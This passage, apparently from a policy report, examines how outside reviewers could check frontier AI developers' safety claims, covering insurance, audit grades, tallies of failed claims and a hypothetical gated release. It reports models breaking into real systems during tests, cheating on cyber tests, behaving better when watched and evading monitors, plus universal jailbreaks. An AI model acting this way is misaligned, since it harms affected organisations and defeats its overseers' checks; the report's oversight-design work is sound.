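Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. A shared body could make it harder for a single developer to dismiss a strict reviewer, especially if the body assigned the reviewers. But if developers paid for the body and appointed its leaders, they would share an interest in standards they could all meet. American stockbrokers pay for a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and a government agency oversees it.

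### Compulsory liability insurance

AI Frontiers' essay recommends making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay for the damage, whereas a verifier loses at most its licence and reputation. The premium would also be an independent estimate of the risk, backed by the insurer's own money. Developers could lower their premiums by improving their safeguards, so they would have a reason to let the insurer inspect their systems.

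This should work best for harms that are fairly common and that insurers can afford to cover, such as break-ins by AI agents, because insurers could learn from past claims. It is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is $1 million. The insurer has little reason to spend $5 million investigating a risk that falls almost entirely on other people. A higher limit would help, but few insurers could pay a claim of $100 billion.

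Competition could also make risk estimates less accurate. If several insurers estimate a risk for which there is hardly any data, the most optimistic one can offer the lowest premium and win the customer. Developers would then be choosing the most optimistic reviewer, though that reviewer would have more at stake than under licensing. Insurers may prefer to avoid the business altogether, since some have already asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. A legal requirement to buy cover could then stop a release because no insurer would sell the cover. That might be the right result for a very dangerous model, but it would also stop a safe model whose risk no insurer knew how to price.

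### Graded audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) focus on what an auditor should be able to see and how much confidence the result deserves. They propose four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 corresponds to the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon, which requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible; at Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

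Readers could use the grades to judge how much weight to give an auditor's approval. For the Nimrod safety case, publishing a grade would have required somebody to state what QinetiQ had examined before it signed. The proposed access is wide, covering the inside of the model, its training, staff interviews and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides computing power before METR had finished it.

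Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. New releases and serious incidents would prompt fresh reviews. The full report would go to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, even if the public saw a redacted version.

The main weakness is that a grade describes only how deeply an auditor looked. An auditor with excellent access can still soften his conclusions to keep a client. To guard against this, the proposal would have auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly reviewer, and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Such moves are common in a field with so few experts. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report on California's law, one has since joined Anthropic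 and another OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. An appendix discusses the risks of letting those companies pay their auditors, and the alternatives. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have practical experience of these problems but also stand to gain from a larger market for audits.

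They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. That board can investigate and fine an accounting firm, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, and that Congress declined.

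## How often do developers' safety claims fail?

An insurer pricing an AI developer's risks, or a reviewer reading its safety case, would like to know how often similar claims have been wrong. Reviewers of the Edinburgh tram could look up how far 46 earlier rail projects had exceeded their estimates, but there is no such table for AI. The public record for 2025 and 2026 is long enough to start one, though the failure rate depends heavily on how one counts.

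### What to count

The failure rate can be measured by counting dated public claims by developers that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that a safeguard holds or that a system is contained. A claim fails if, within a set period, the developer corrects it, an incident contradicts it or an outsider finds it false. A claim does not fail just because the argument for it is weak. For example, METR thought Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence but agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, so that claim held.

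The counting period has to be long because failures can go unnoticed for months. A count that ended after six months would have missed the January 2026 break-in by Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found only in August.

Many safety claims are too vague to be proved false. In its report on its three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI made a testable claim that none of them reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but nobody could disprove its statement that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risks. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* complains that developers seldom say what result would change their minds. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and did not explain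 why.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from 92 published documents about AI models. Only 26.3% of the safety claims had good support, and 28.1% had none. The ratings don't measure whether the claims were true, but the study shows that a researcher can list claims systematically before knowing which ones failed.

### Nine claims, counted two ways

OpenAI rated the cyber ability of its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as "High", one level below "Critical". After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached Critical. OpenAI later said it could not rule out Critical ability in its next model, but still described the earlier ones as High.

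The best counts for safeguards come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that testers found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse, in every system whose safeguards they tested. AISI has studied more than 30 systems in all but does not say how many had their safeguards tested. If the claim is that nobody can defeat the safeguards, the failure rate is 100%. Effort is a more useful measure. Jailbreaking one model took an expert 10 minutes, while jailbreaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

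Such findings often come before a developer has finalized its safeguards. AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyber requests in GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so nobody can tell from the public record whether OpenAI's claim about the final safeguards was correct.

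A safety claim that states the minimum cost of an attack can hold even when a claim of complete protection fails, as Claude Fable 5 shows. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, June 2026) reported that somebody had already bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks. A month later the research organisation FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. FAR.AI did break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. Forkast reports that AISI did find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, though its testers may have spent more or attacked an earlier version.

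Containment claims are harder to find. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet access. The isolation was more a working assumption than a published claim, so a list of public claims would omit it, along with OpenAI's belief that its own agents were isolated.

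Anthropic said in July that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation after a fuller study. It now thinks the models tended to misread evidence in ways that let them continue the task, and it regrets relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The table scores these claims and four from earlier reviews. The broad count includes working assumptions and treats any credible contrary finding as a failure. The narrow count includes only published claims, and treats a claim as failed only if the developer corrected it or a clear finding that nobody seriously disputes contradicts it.

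| Type | Claim | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming | Held | Held |
| Capability | Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher | Held | Held |
| Capability | OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.6 Sol were below "Critical" in cyber ability | Failed | Held |
| Capability | AI had not yet doubled Anthropic's rate of progress | Failed | Held |
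| Safeguard | Claude Fable 5's restrictions would prevent its use for cyberattacks | Failed | Held |
| Safeguard | Anthropic's biological safeguards were as good as it had first reported | Failed | Failed |
| Containment | OpenAI's agents were isolated during cyber tests | Failed | Excluded |
| Containment | Claude had no internet access during cyber tests | Failed | Excluded |
| Behaviour | Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated | Failed | Failed |

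Seven of nine claims failed by the broad count and two of seven by the narrow one. Neither figure is an estimate of how often safety claims fail, because the table includes only claims that somebody looked into. A proper count would track every claim that developers made in a given year, including the many that held up and drew no attention.

### What a short record can show

Suppose somebody compiles such a list. With k failures in n claims, and no prior reason to favour one failure rate over another (a "uniform prior"), the chance that the next claim fails is

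(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The figures below are invented.

| Type | Claims | Failures | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 8 | 0 | 1/10 = 10% |
| Safeguard | 8 | 3 | 4/10 = 40% |
| Containment | 4 | 0 | 1/6 = 17% |
| All | 20 | 3 | 4/22 = 18% |

Three failures in 20 claims give an expected failure rate of 18%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 36% (the 95% range). Splitting the claims by type makes the estimates less reliable. No containment or capability claim ever failed, but the containment claims appear riskier because there are fewer of them, so the prior has more effect on their estimated rate.

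Even if none of the 20 claims had failed, the record would not be very reassuring. The expected failure rate would be 1/22, or about 5%, and the 95% upper bound would be about 14%, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05.

It would take about 3,000 comparable claims with no failures to support the conclusion that fewer than one in 1,000 fail. If five developers each made 20 such claims a year, they would need 30 years to reach 3,000.

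### Why past claims are a poor guide

Even thirty years of safety claims would not be comparable, because the models change too fast. AISI measures a model's cyber ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A sloppy test can be good enough when a developer's model is far below a threshold, but the same test may give the wrong answer a year later, when the model is close to it. The claims also changed during 2025, when the leading developers began to say that their models might have dangerous biological abilities and that safeguards would prevent misuse.

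It is often unclear whether an updated model needs a new safety claim. In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6% on a test of symbolic reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. For *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Model Republic asked Google about new risk evaluations. Google first replied that the evaluations for the older model applied, then later said it had done additional ones. Observers could disagree about whether to count this as one claim or two.

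Claims also depend on one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, so a mistake about the stronger model could undermine the claim about the weaker one. Claims that rely on the same equipment or procedures can also fail together. One outside partner built all the tests in which Claude reached the internet. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of a model's written reasoning to the software that scores the model in training. METR had asked Anthropic about this kind of training pressure in 2025. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models. If the 20 clean claims in the invented example came in four groups of five, and the claims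 in each group were either all true or all false, they would count as four independent claims, and the upper bound would rise from 14% to 53%.

Some failures never become public. METR let companies withdraw silently from its study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at any point before they approved the use of their private information. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get access to new models from either company, though AISI has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If only half of all failures become public, three known failures in 20 would mean about six in total, and the expected rate would rise from 18% to 32%.

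The companies that disclose the most will look worst in a count of known failures. Six of the nine claims in the table are Anthropic's, probably in part because it publishes more about its own lapses and gives METR more to examine. Its August risk report has a section on unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz. A regulator that ranked developers by known failures would give them a reason to stop looking for failures.

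A failure rate can depend more on the choice of denominator than on the number of failures. Anthropic first found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. It then searched 481 million transcripts, and its total rose to seven runs, or one in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 even though the count had risen, because the wider search included much material unrelated to cyber tests.

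AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026. In 10 runs (8%), AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access because it had earlier judged the risk acceptable. The mistake was in that judgement rather than in containment, and AISI says it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. The overall rate describes none of the models well, because Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%) and the other five models in none of 44.

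The largest difficulty is that a failed claim is rarely a disaster. AISI found no real-world harm from its incident. In the worst of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. With cost overruns, the overrun and the budget are both measured in money, so the uplift applies directly. Predicting catastrophes from failed claims also requires the chance that a failure leads to a catastrophe, and there is no record from which to estimate it. Even after ten failures without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on that chance would be 26%, which is too high to be useful.

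### A margin for capabilities that tests miss

An uplift may work better for test scores than for whole claims. A test can show that a model has a capability, but a model that fails the test may still have it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore calls test results lower bounds on capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

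A model's test scores depend on elicitation, the work testers do to get its best performance, such as giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

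AI Lab Watch collected three large gaps.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on AI research tasks, tested by Anthropic and by METR | 0.21 | 0.51 | 2.4 |
| A Google DeepMind model on AI research tasks, with one attempt and with several | 0.15 | 0.72 | 4.8 |
| A Meta model on a set of cyber tests, run by Meta and then by other researchers | 5% | 100% | 20 |

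The author calls these examples cherry-picked, and Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The Meta model turned out to lack dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its test was very poor.

AISI has measured the gap more systematically. After it spent two weeks improving one leading model's tools and instructions, the model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On a standard test of software engineering, the best outside tools raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, though the gap has since narrowed. AISI says its results may still be too low, because it often cannot retrain the models and gives them less computing power than they could use.

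A reviewer could turn such measurements into an uplift by pairing each result a developer published with the best result anyone later got from the same model on the same test. If, to use invented figures, the later score was no more than double the first in eight of ten pairs, the P80 margin is a factor of two. If a developer treats 50% on some test as dangerous and its new model scores 30%, the adjusted score is 60%, and the reviewer should assume that the model has the capability.

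Reviewers who use old results also need to allow for progress since then. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every eight months, a new model should manage tasks 1.7 times as long as one from six months earlier, or 2.4 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. In February, a reviewer still using AISI's November estimate of eight months would have allowed too little.

Multiplying a model's score has no effect when the score is zero, and a model that fails every attempt is the one a developer would most like to call safe. Adding a fixed number of points avoids this problem, but AISI's 10 points came from one model on one set of tasks, and nobody has shown that they apply elsewhere.

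Some scores are also too high. According to The Decoder, AISI found that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 cyber test runs (14.1%), and that Claude Mythos Preview, which cheated least, cheated in 7.8%. If testers count cheating as success, adjusting the score upward makes the error larger. For biological and chemical weapons, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether tests underestimate or overestimate the risk, so it is also unclear whether a margin should raise or lower those results.

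A margin also cannot make up for a missing test. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how Claude Mythos 5 would behave in its incident, because the company had never tried a cyber exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Models may also behave differently for testers. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce found models tend to answer more cautiously when they believe they are talking to an AI company's employee, though the effect was small on average.

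OpenAI's decision about its next model suggests a cruder rule that needs no multiplier. The company acted once it could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability, without waiting for proof of it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the ability is absent, but the developer still decides what its tests have ruled out.

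## Applying these methods to an AI release decision

Independent gates could take part of that judgement away from the developer. A hypothetical company plans to train Heron, a coding model designed to work alone for days at a time. It wants its own staff to use Heron before it sells the model. The company accepts terms that no AI developer has yet accepted in full. An outside body assigns six reviewers from a pool and pays them a fixed fee, much as in the Gujarat experiment. The reviewers can see anything the company's safety staff can see. At each gate, a committee of board members who are not part of management decides whether Heron may proceed.

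### Three gates

| | Before large-scale training | Before staff use | Before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the company contain the model while it trains, and stop the run? | Could the model do serious harm inside the company, on purpose or by mistake? | Will the safeguards hold, and did staff use bear out the earlier case? |
| Documents due | Training plan, design of the isolated environment, forecast of abilities, conditions for stopping | Safety case for a named version, raw test records, list of tools and permissions, incidents in training | Updated safety case, full log of staff use, results of attacks on the final safeguards, plan for withdrawal |
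| Reviewers' own estimate | Chance that the model reaches the internet | Chance of a serious incident in three months | Share of bad actions that the monitors miss |
| Decision-maker | Board committee | Board committee | Board committee |

At each gate, the reviewers receive a description of the system and the raw records, and write down their own estimate of the risk before reading the company's argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this order. Without it, the company's estimate may influence the reviewers', as the asking price influenced the estate agents' valuations. The company gives the committee its own estimate beforehand, so neither side can adjust its figure to the other's. The reviewers then write a counter-case, the company replies in writing, and the committee reads both.

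Before training, the reviewers estimate a 5% chance that Heron will reach the internet, and the company estimates 0.5%. The counter-case concerns a server that downloads software for the isolated environment and that nobody has ever attacked in a test. The company attacks the server, finds a way through and closes the gap. The committee approves the run on condition that staff pass an unannounced shutdown drill. It also sets the risk limit for the next gate before anyone knows which limit would suit the company.

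The safety case for staff use claims that Heron could not cause a serious incident, meaning one that costs more than $10 million, because it could not hide a harmful action from the monitors. The company estimates a 2% chance that Heron will attempt or propose a harmful action within three months and a 1% chance that the controls will then fail, for an overall risk of 0.02%. The reviewers estimate 5% and 20%, for an overall risk of 1%. All four inputs are guesses, and averaging the totals would be pointless, but comparing the inputs shows where the two sides disagree. Their estimates differ by a factor of 2.5 for Heron's behaviour and 20 for the controls, which together account for the 50-fold difference in overall risk, so the reviewers spend most of their time on the controls.

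They discover that staff will let Heron change the settings of live servers. A tired engineer could approve a disastrous change that Heron had not tried to hide. The company removes this access and requires two people to approve other risky changes. The reviewers then lower their estimate of the chance of control failure to 4% and their estimate of the total risk to 0.2%. This is below the committee's limit of 0.25%, so the committee lets 200 engineers use Heron.

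Two months later, the log of staff use contains three attempts by Heron to get around a restriction. The monitors caught two, and an engineer happened to notice the third. By the formula for short records, the reviewers should expect the monitors to miss about 40% of such attempts. The true figure could be higher because the log omits any that nobody noticed. The company puts the miss rate at 1% in its updated case. If that were right, the chance of at least one miss in three attempts would be about 3%.

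The company answers that the third attempt was of an unfamiliar kind and that it has added a second monitor. The answer is reasonable, but nobody has tested the new monitor on real work. The committee refuses a general release but lets 50 business customers use Heron, provided a person approves each step. It also asks for a longer record.

### Reopening a gate

An approval covers one version of Heron in one use. It lapses after four months, and any of these events reopens a gate sooner:

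- a score on a dangerous-capability test more than 10% above that of the version reviewed
- new tools, permissions, memory or kinds of user
- a change to the safeguards or monitors
- an incident, or news of a threat, that contradicts a claim in the safety case.

The company must report all such changes, but the reviewers decide whether one crosses a limit. If it does, Heron goes back to the earliest gate whose question the change affects. For example, if the company wants to give Heron a long-term memory, the staff-use gate reopens, and the approved version stays in use during the review. After an incident, the company suspends the affected use.

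The company always compares each update with the version the reviewers examined. If it compared each update only with the previous one, three updates that each raised a score by 4% would all stay under the 10% limit, even though together they would raise the score by 12.5%.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This episode is good evidence for a separate staff-use gate. Under the rule above, outside reviewers would also have judged whether the new tests were good enough for access to resume.

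### What a four-week review requires

The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, or 80 working days. If a developer allows four weeks, a team of four could put in the same number of working days but might not finish in time, because several steps have to wait for others.

| Working days | Step | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Reviewers study the system and estimate the risk | Delivery of the system description and raw records |
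| 3–4 | Each reviewer reads the safety case alone and lists doubts | The reviewers' own estimate |
| 5–10 | The team divides up the argument, tests, controls and interviews | Everyone's separate list of doubts |
| 11–13 | Reviewers write the counter-case | The findings |
| 14–17 | The company replies | The counter-case |
| 18–19 | Reviewers assess the reply and revise their estimate | The reply |
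| 20 | The committee decides | The revised estimate |

The DeepMind reviewers completed only one round of criticism, which corresponds to the first 13 days of this timetable. Doing 80 days of work in 13 days takes about six people. Six days for the detailed analysis is also realistic, because the six members of the DeepMind team each spent one day a week for six weeks on their structured review.

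Adding reviewers would not shorten the review much. Only the analysis is easy to divide among more people, so doubling the team to 12 might cut that stage from six days to three and the whole review from 20 days to 17. Every reviewer still has to read the safety case, and the company still needs time to answer.

A review by six people over four weeks takes six person-months, so three gates take 18. Each review includes four days of waiting for the reply, when the reviewers could repeat some of the company's tests. The total is less than the 24 person-months that Apollo Research could spend on its pilot at OpenAI. A study as large as Apollo's would need 24 people to finish in four weeks, and they still couldn't observe four months of training.

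Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe time allowances for outside evaluators of less than a week to more than 20 working days, so four weeks is fairly generous. The timetable assumes that every document arrives on the first day. If any are missing, reviewers will spend their time reconstructing what the company already knows, as the DeepMind team did. Reviewers should be able to return an incomplete safety case on day 4, and the 20 days should restart when the company resubmits it. If the reviewers run out of time, the gate should stay closed, since a company could otherwise win approval by answering questions slowly.

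### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A company could save money by asking one of its own staff to argue against release. OpenAI plans something like this for its training runs. Research on group decisions suggests that an assigned critic is better than none but less effective than someone who really disagrees.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissent with devil's advocacy in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018). Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people shared her preference for a low award. In some groups, another person argued for a high award. Some participants believed this person was sincere, while others heard the same arguments knowing that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

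*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate in the earlier study mainly led people to strengthen the view they already held. A new experiment compared real dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The real dissenters prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. The result for the advocate known to agree is particularly awkward for companies, because it suggests that even a sincere critic becomes less effective when the criticism is assigned. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

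These experiments measured what people thought of, but a committee can think of many objections and still make the wrong decision. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) measured decisions by asking 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, each member had only part of the information, and that part pointed to the wrong candidate. These groups could identify the best candidate only by combining what their members knew.

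| Group | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone first preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Members disagreed, and somebody preferred the best candidate | 62% (26 of 42) |
| Everyone had all the information | 100% (19 of 19) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong, although that result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, versus 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up more of the available facts. But sharing all the information worked far better than any kind of dissent. A critic who sees only the company's summary therefore cannot make up for missing records. Release decisions are also harder than this exercise, which had a correct answer that the groups could work out from the facts.

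Assigned critics still have some value. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two research reviews which found that techniques such as devil's advocacy improve group decisions. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, found that real disagreement was better than devil's advocacy at preventing a one-sided search for information.

Real disagreement and a formal critic may work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a failing plan. Groups did this less when their members really disagreed and one of them also had the formal role of critic. A company that has just paid for a large training run faces a similar temptation.

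Nearly all of this evidence comes from short experiments. Jason Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, notes that less research has been done inside organisations, and that there is little general evidence that red teams (groups set up to attack a plan) improve decisions. The research therefore supports a modest change to the procedure. The reviewers' separate estimates, written on the second day, show who is really worried about Heron. The most worried reviewer should lead the counter-case and present it to the committee in person.

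Reviewers also need to find the dissenters inside the company. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". A company that approves the list of interviewees can leave out the employees most likely to point out those blind spots. The reviewers should choose whom to interview, and pick some of them at random.

### How AI differs from public works

Norway can check its cost reviewers' estimates against the final cost of each finished project. If Heron causes no catastrophe, that will show very little about whether a 0.1% estimate of the risk should have been 1%. The independent estimate is still useful for finding disagreements, as it was at the staff-use gate, but nobody can check its accuracy on the risk that matters most.

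Reviewers and developers could instead build a forecasting record on smaller questions whose answers will become known, such as whether a serious monitoring failure will occur in the first month. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose the reviewers say 30% and the company says 5%. The reviewers would score 0.49 and the company 0.90 if the failure happens, compared with 0.09 and 0.0025 if it doesn't. One result is weak evidence, but a few dozen could expose a company that is regularly too optimistic. Even then, skill at predicting small failures might not extend to catastrophes.

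A finance ministry's control over money is harder to reproduce inside a company. A ministry can refuse to fund a bridge, but the company that wants to sell Heron also pays for it. The committee could gain some of a ministry's power if the company's computers needed its approval before allocating processors for a large run or opening access to the finished model. But the company's board could later take this power away, and few existing laws would stop it. The committee's members also have a duty to the company. A gate within a company is therefore closer to a British gateway review than to a Treasury refusal.

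Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that AI models increasingly behave better when they are being tested, a problem that bridge inspectors don't face. This weakens the reviewers' tests as well as the company's. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a dangerous model recognises all of the reviewers' tests and behaves well in them. If it doesn't recognise them, it has a 50% chance of failing each one. The chance that it passes ten tests in a row is then just over 80%, compared with about one in 1,000 if it could never recognise a test.

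Reviewers therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour in a test, such as records of real work and examination of its internal workings. They can also run an unannounced drill to see how quickly the company's staff can shut the model down, whatever the model believes. As Apollo Research points out, many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Sometimes reviewers will have to report that they can't reach a conclusion. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its work, records that the organisation declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, a committee should treat such an answer as a reason to withhold approval or to approve a more limited use.

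Delay does more harm to an AI company than to most public projects. Edinburgh's council has no rival tram to worry about while it waits for a review, but three four-week reviews could give Heron's competitors 12 weeks to catch up. Reviewers can save some of this time by studying the system while the company is still preparing its case, though they cannot finish until it has settled on a final version. The remaining delay falls hardest on the company that accepts the strictest review, and it would matter less if every leading developer faced the same gates. According to Apollo Research, leaders of frontier AI companies called in September 2026 for pacing the frontier, with embedded evaluators as the first step. A common timetable for reviews would be a practical way to act on this.

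Finding the reviewers may be harder than paying them. If five developers each release four major models a year, and each model has three gate reviews, that makes 60 reviews a year. At six person-months each, the reviews would need 30 people working full-time, not counting repeat reviews when a gate is reopened. Many people with the right knowledge have worked for an AI developer or hope to. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors, but strict rules also leave fewer people eligible.

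Some reviewers, however, can come from outside AI. The DeepMind review combined AI experts with safety engineers, and some of its best questions, such as what the whole system consisted of, are routine in safety engineering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations form consortia when none has all the skills needed. For Heron, two or three AI specialists with declared ties could work alongside engineers from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, whose careers don't depend on AI.

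### Will review become a ritual?

Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". This is a real danger, since the independent adviser for the Nimrod aircraft signed off a safety case without reading it. It isn't inevitable, though. Anthropic corrected its pilot report in response to METR's questions.

A committee could measure how carefully reviewers work by having an outsider plant faults in the safety case. Suppose the outsider plants five and the reviewers find four of them, along with 12 genuine faults. If genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about 80% of the genuine faults too, so the case had about 15 and they missed three. Genuine faults are probably harder to find, so the reviewers likely missed more than three. A reviewer who finds none of the planted faults has probably not read the case carefully. The committee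 would have to remove the planted faults before making its decision.

The committee should also record what each review changed. If many gate reviews in a row change nothing, the company may be doing excellent work or the reviewers may have stopped looking for problems, and the planted faults would help show which. The committee should not count objections, because reviewers would then add trivial ones. The counter-case should be limited to the few arguments that could change the decision.

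### Will criticism discourage publication?

DeepMind published an unusually detailed safety case and received a list of 20 objections, an embarrassment it would have avoided by publishing nothing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* acknowledges that such criticism could discourage developers from sharing their cases. The reviewers tried to reduce this risk by praising DeepMind's openness and describing many of the gaps as common to the whole field.

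Polite reviewing will help only a little while companies lose nothing by staying silent. A better answer is to make review independent of publication. Heron's reviewers get the full safety case whether or not the company publishes it, so keeping it secret does not spare the company any criticism. The public gets a shorter version, published together with the counter-case, the company's reply and the committee's decision, so that nobody reads the criticism without the reply. Where the company has to withhold evidence, it should say that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument, as the DeepMind reviewers recommend.

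Companies might still respond with vaguer claims, which are harder to criticise. The reviewers can deal with this on day 4 by returning any case that does not state what result would prove it wrong.
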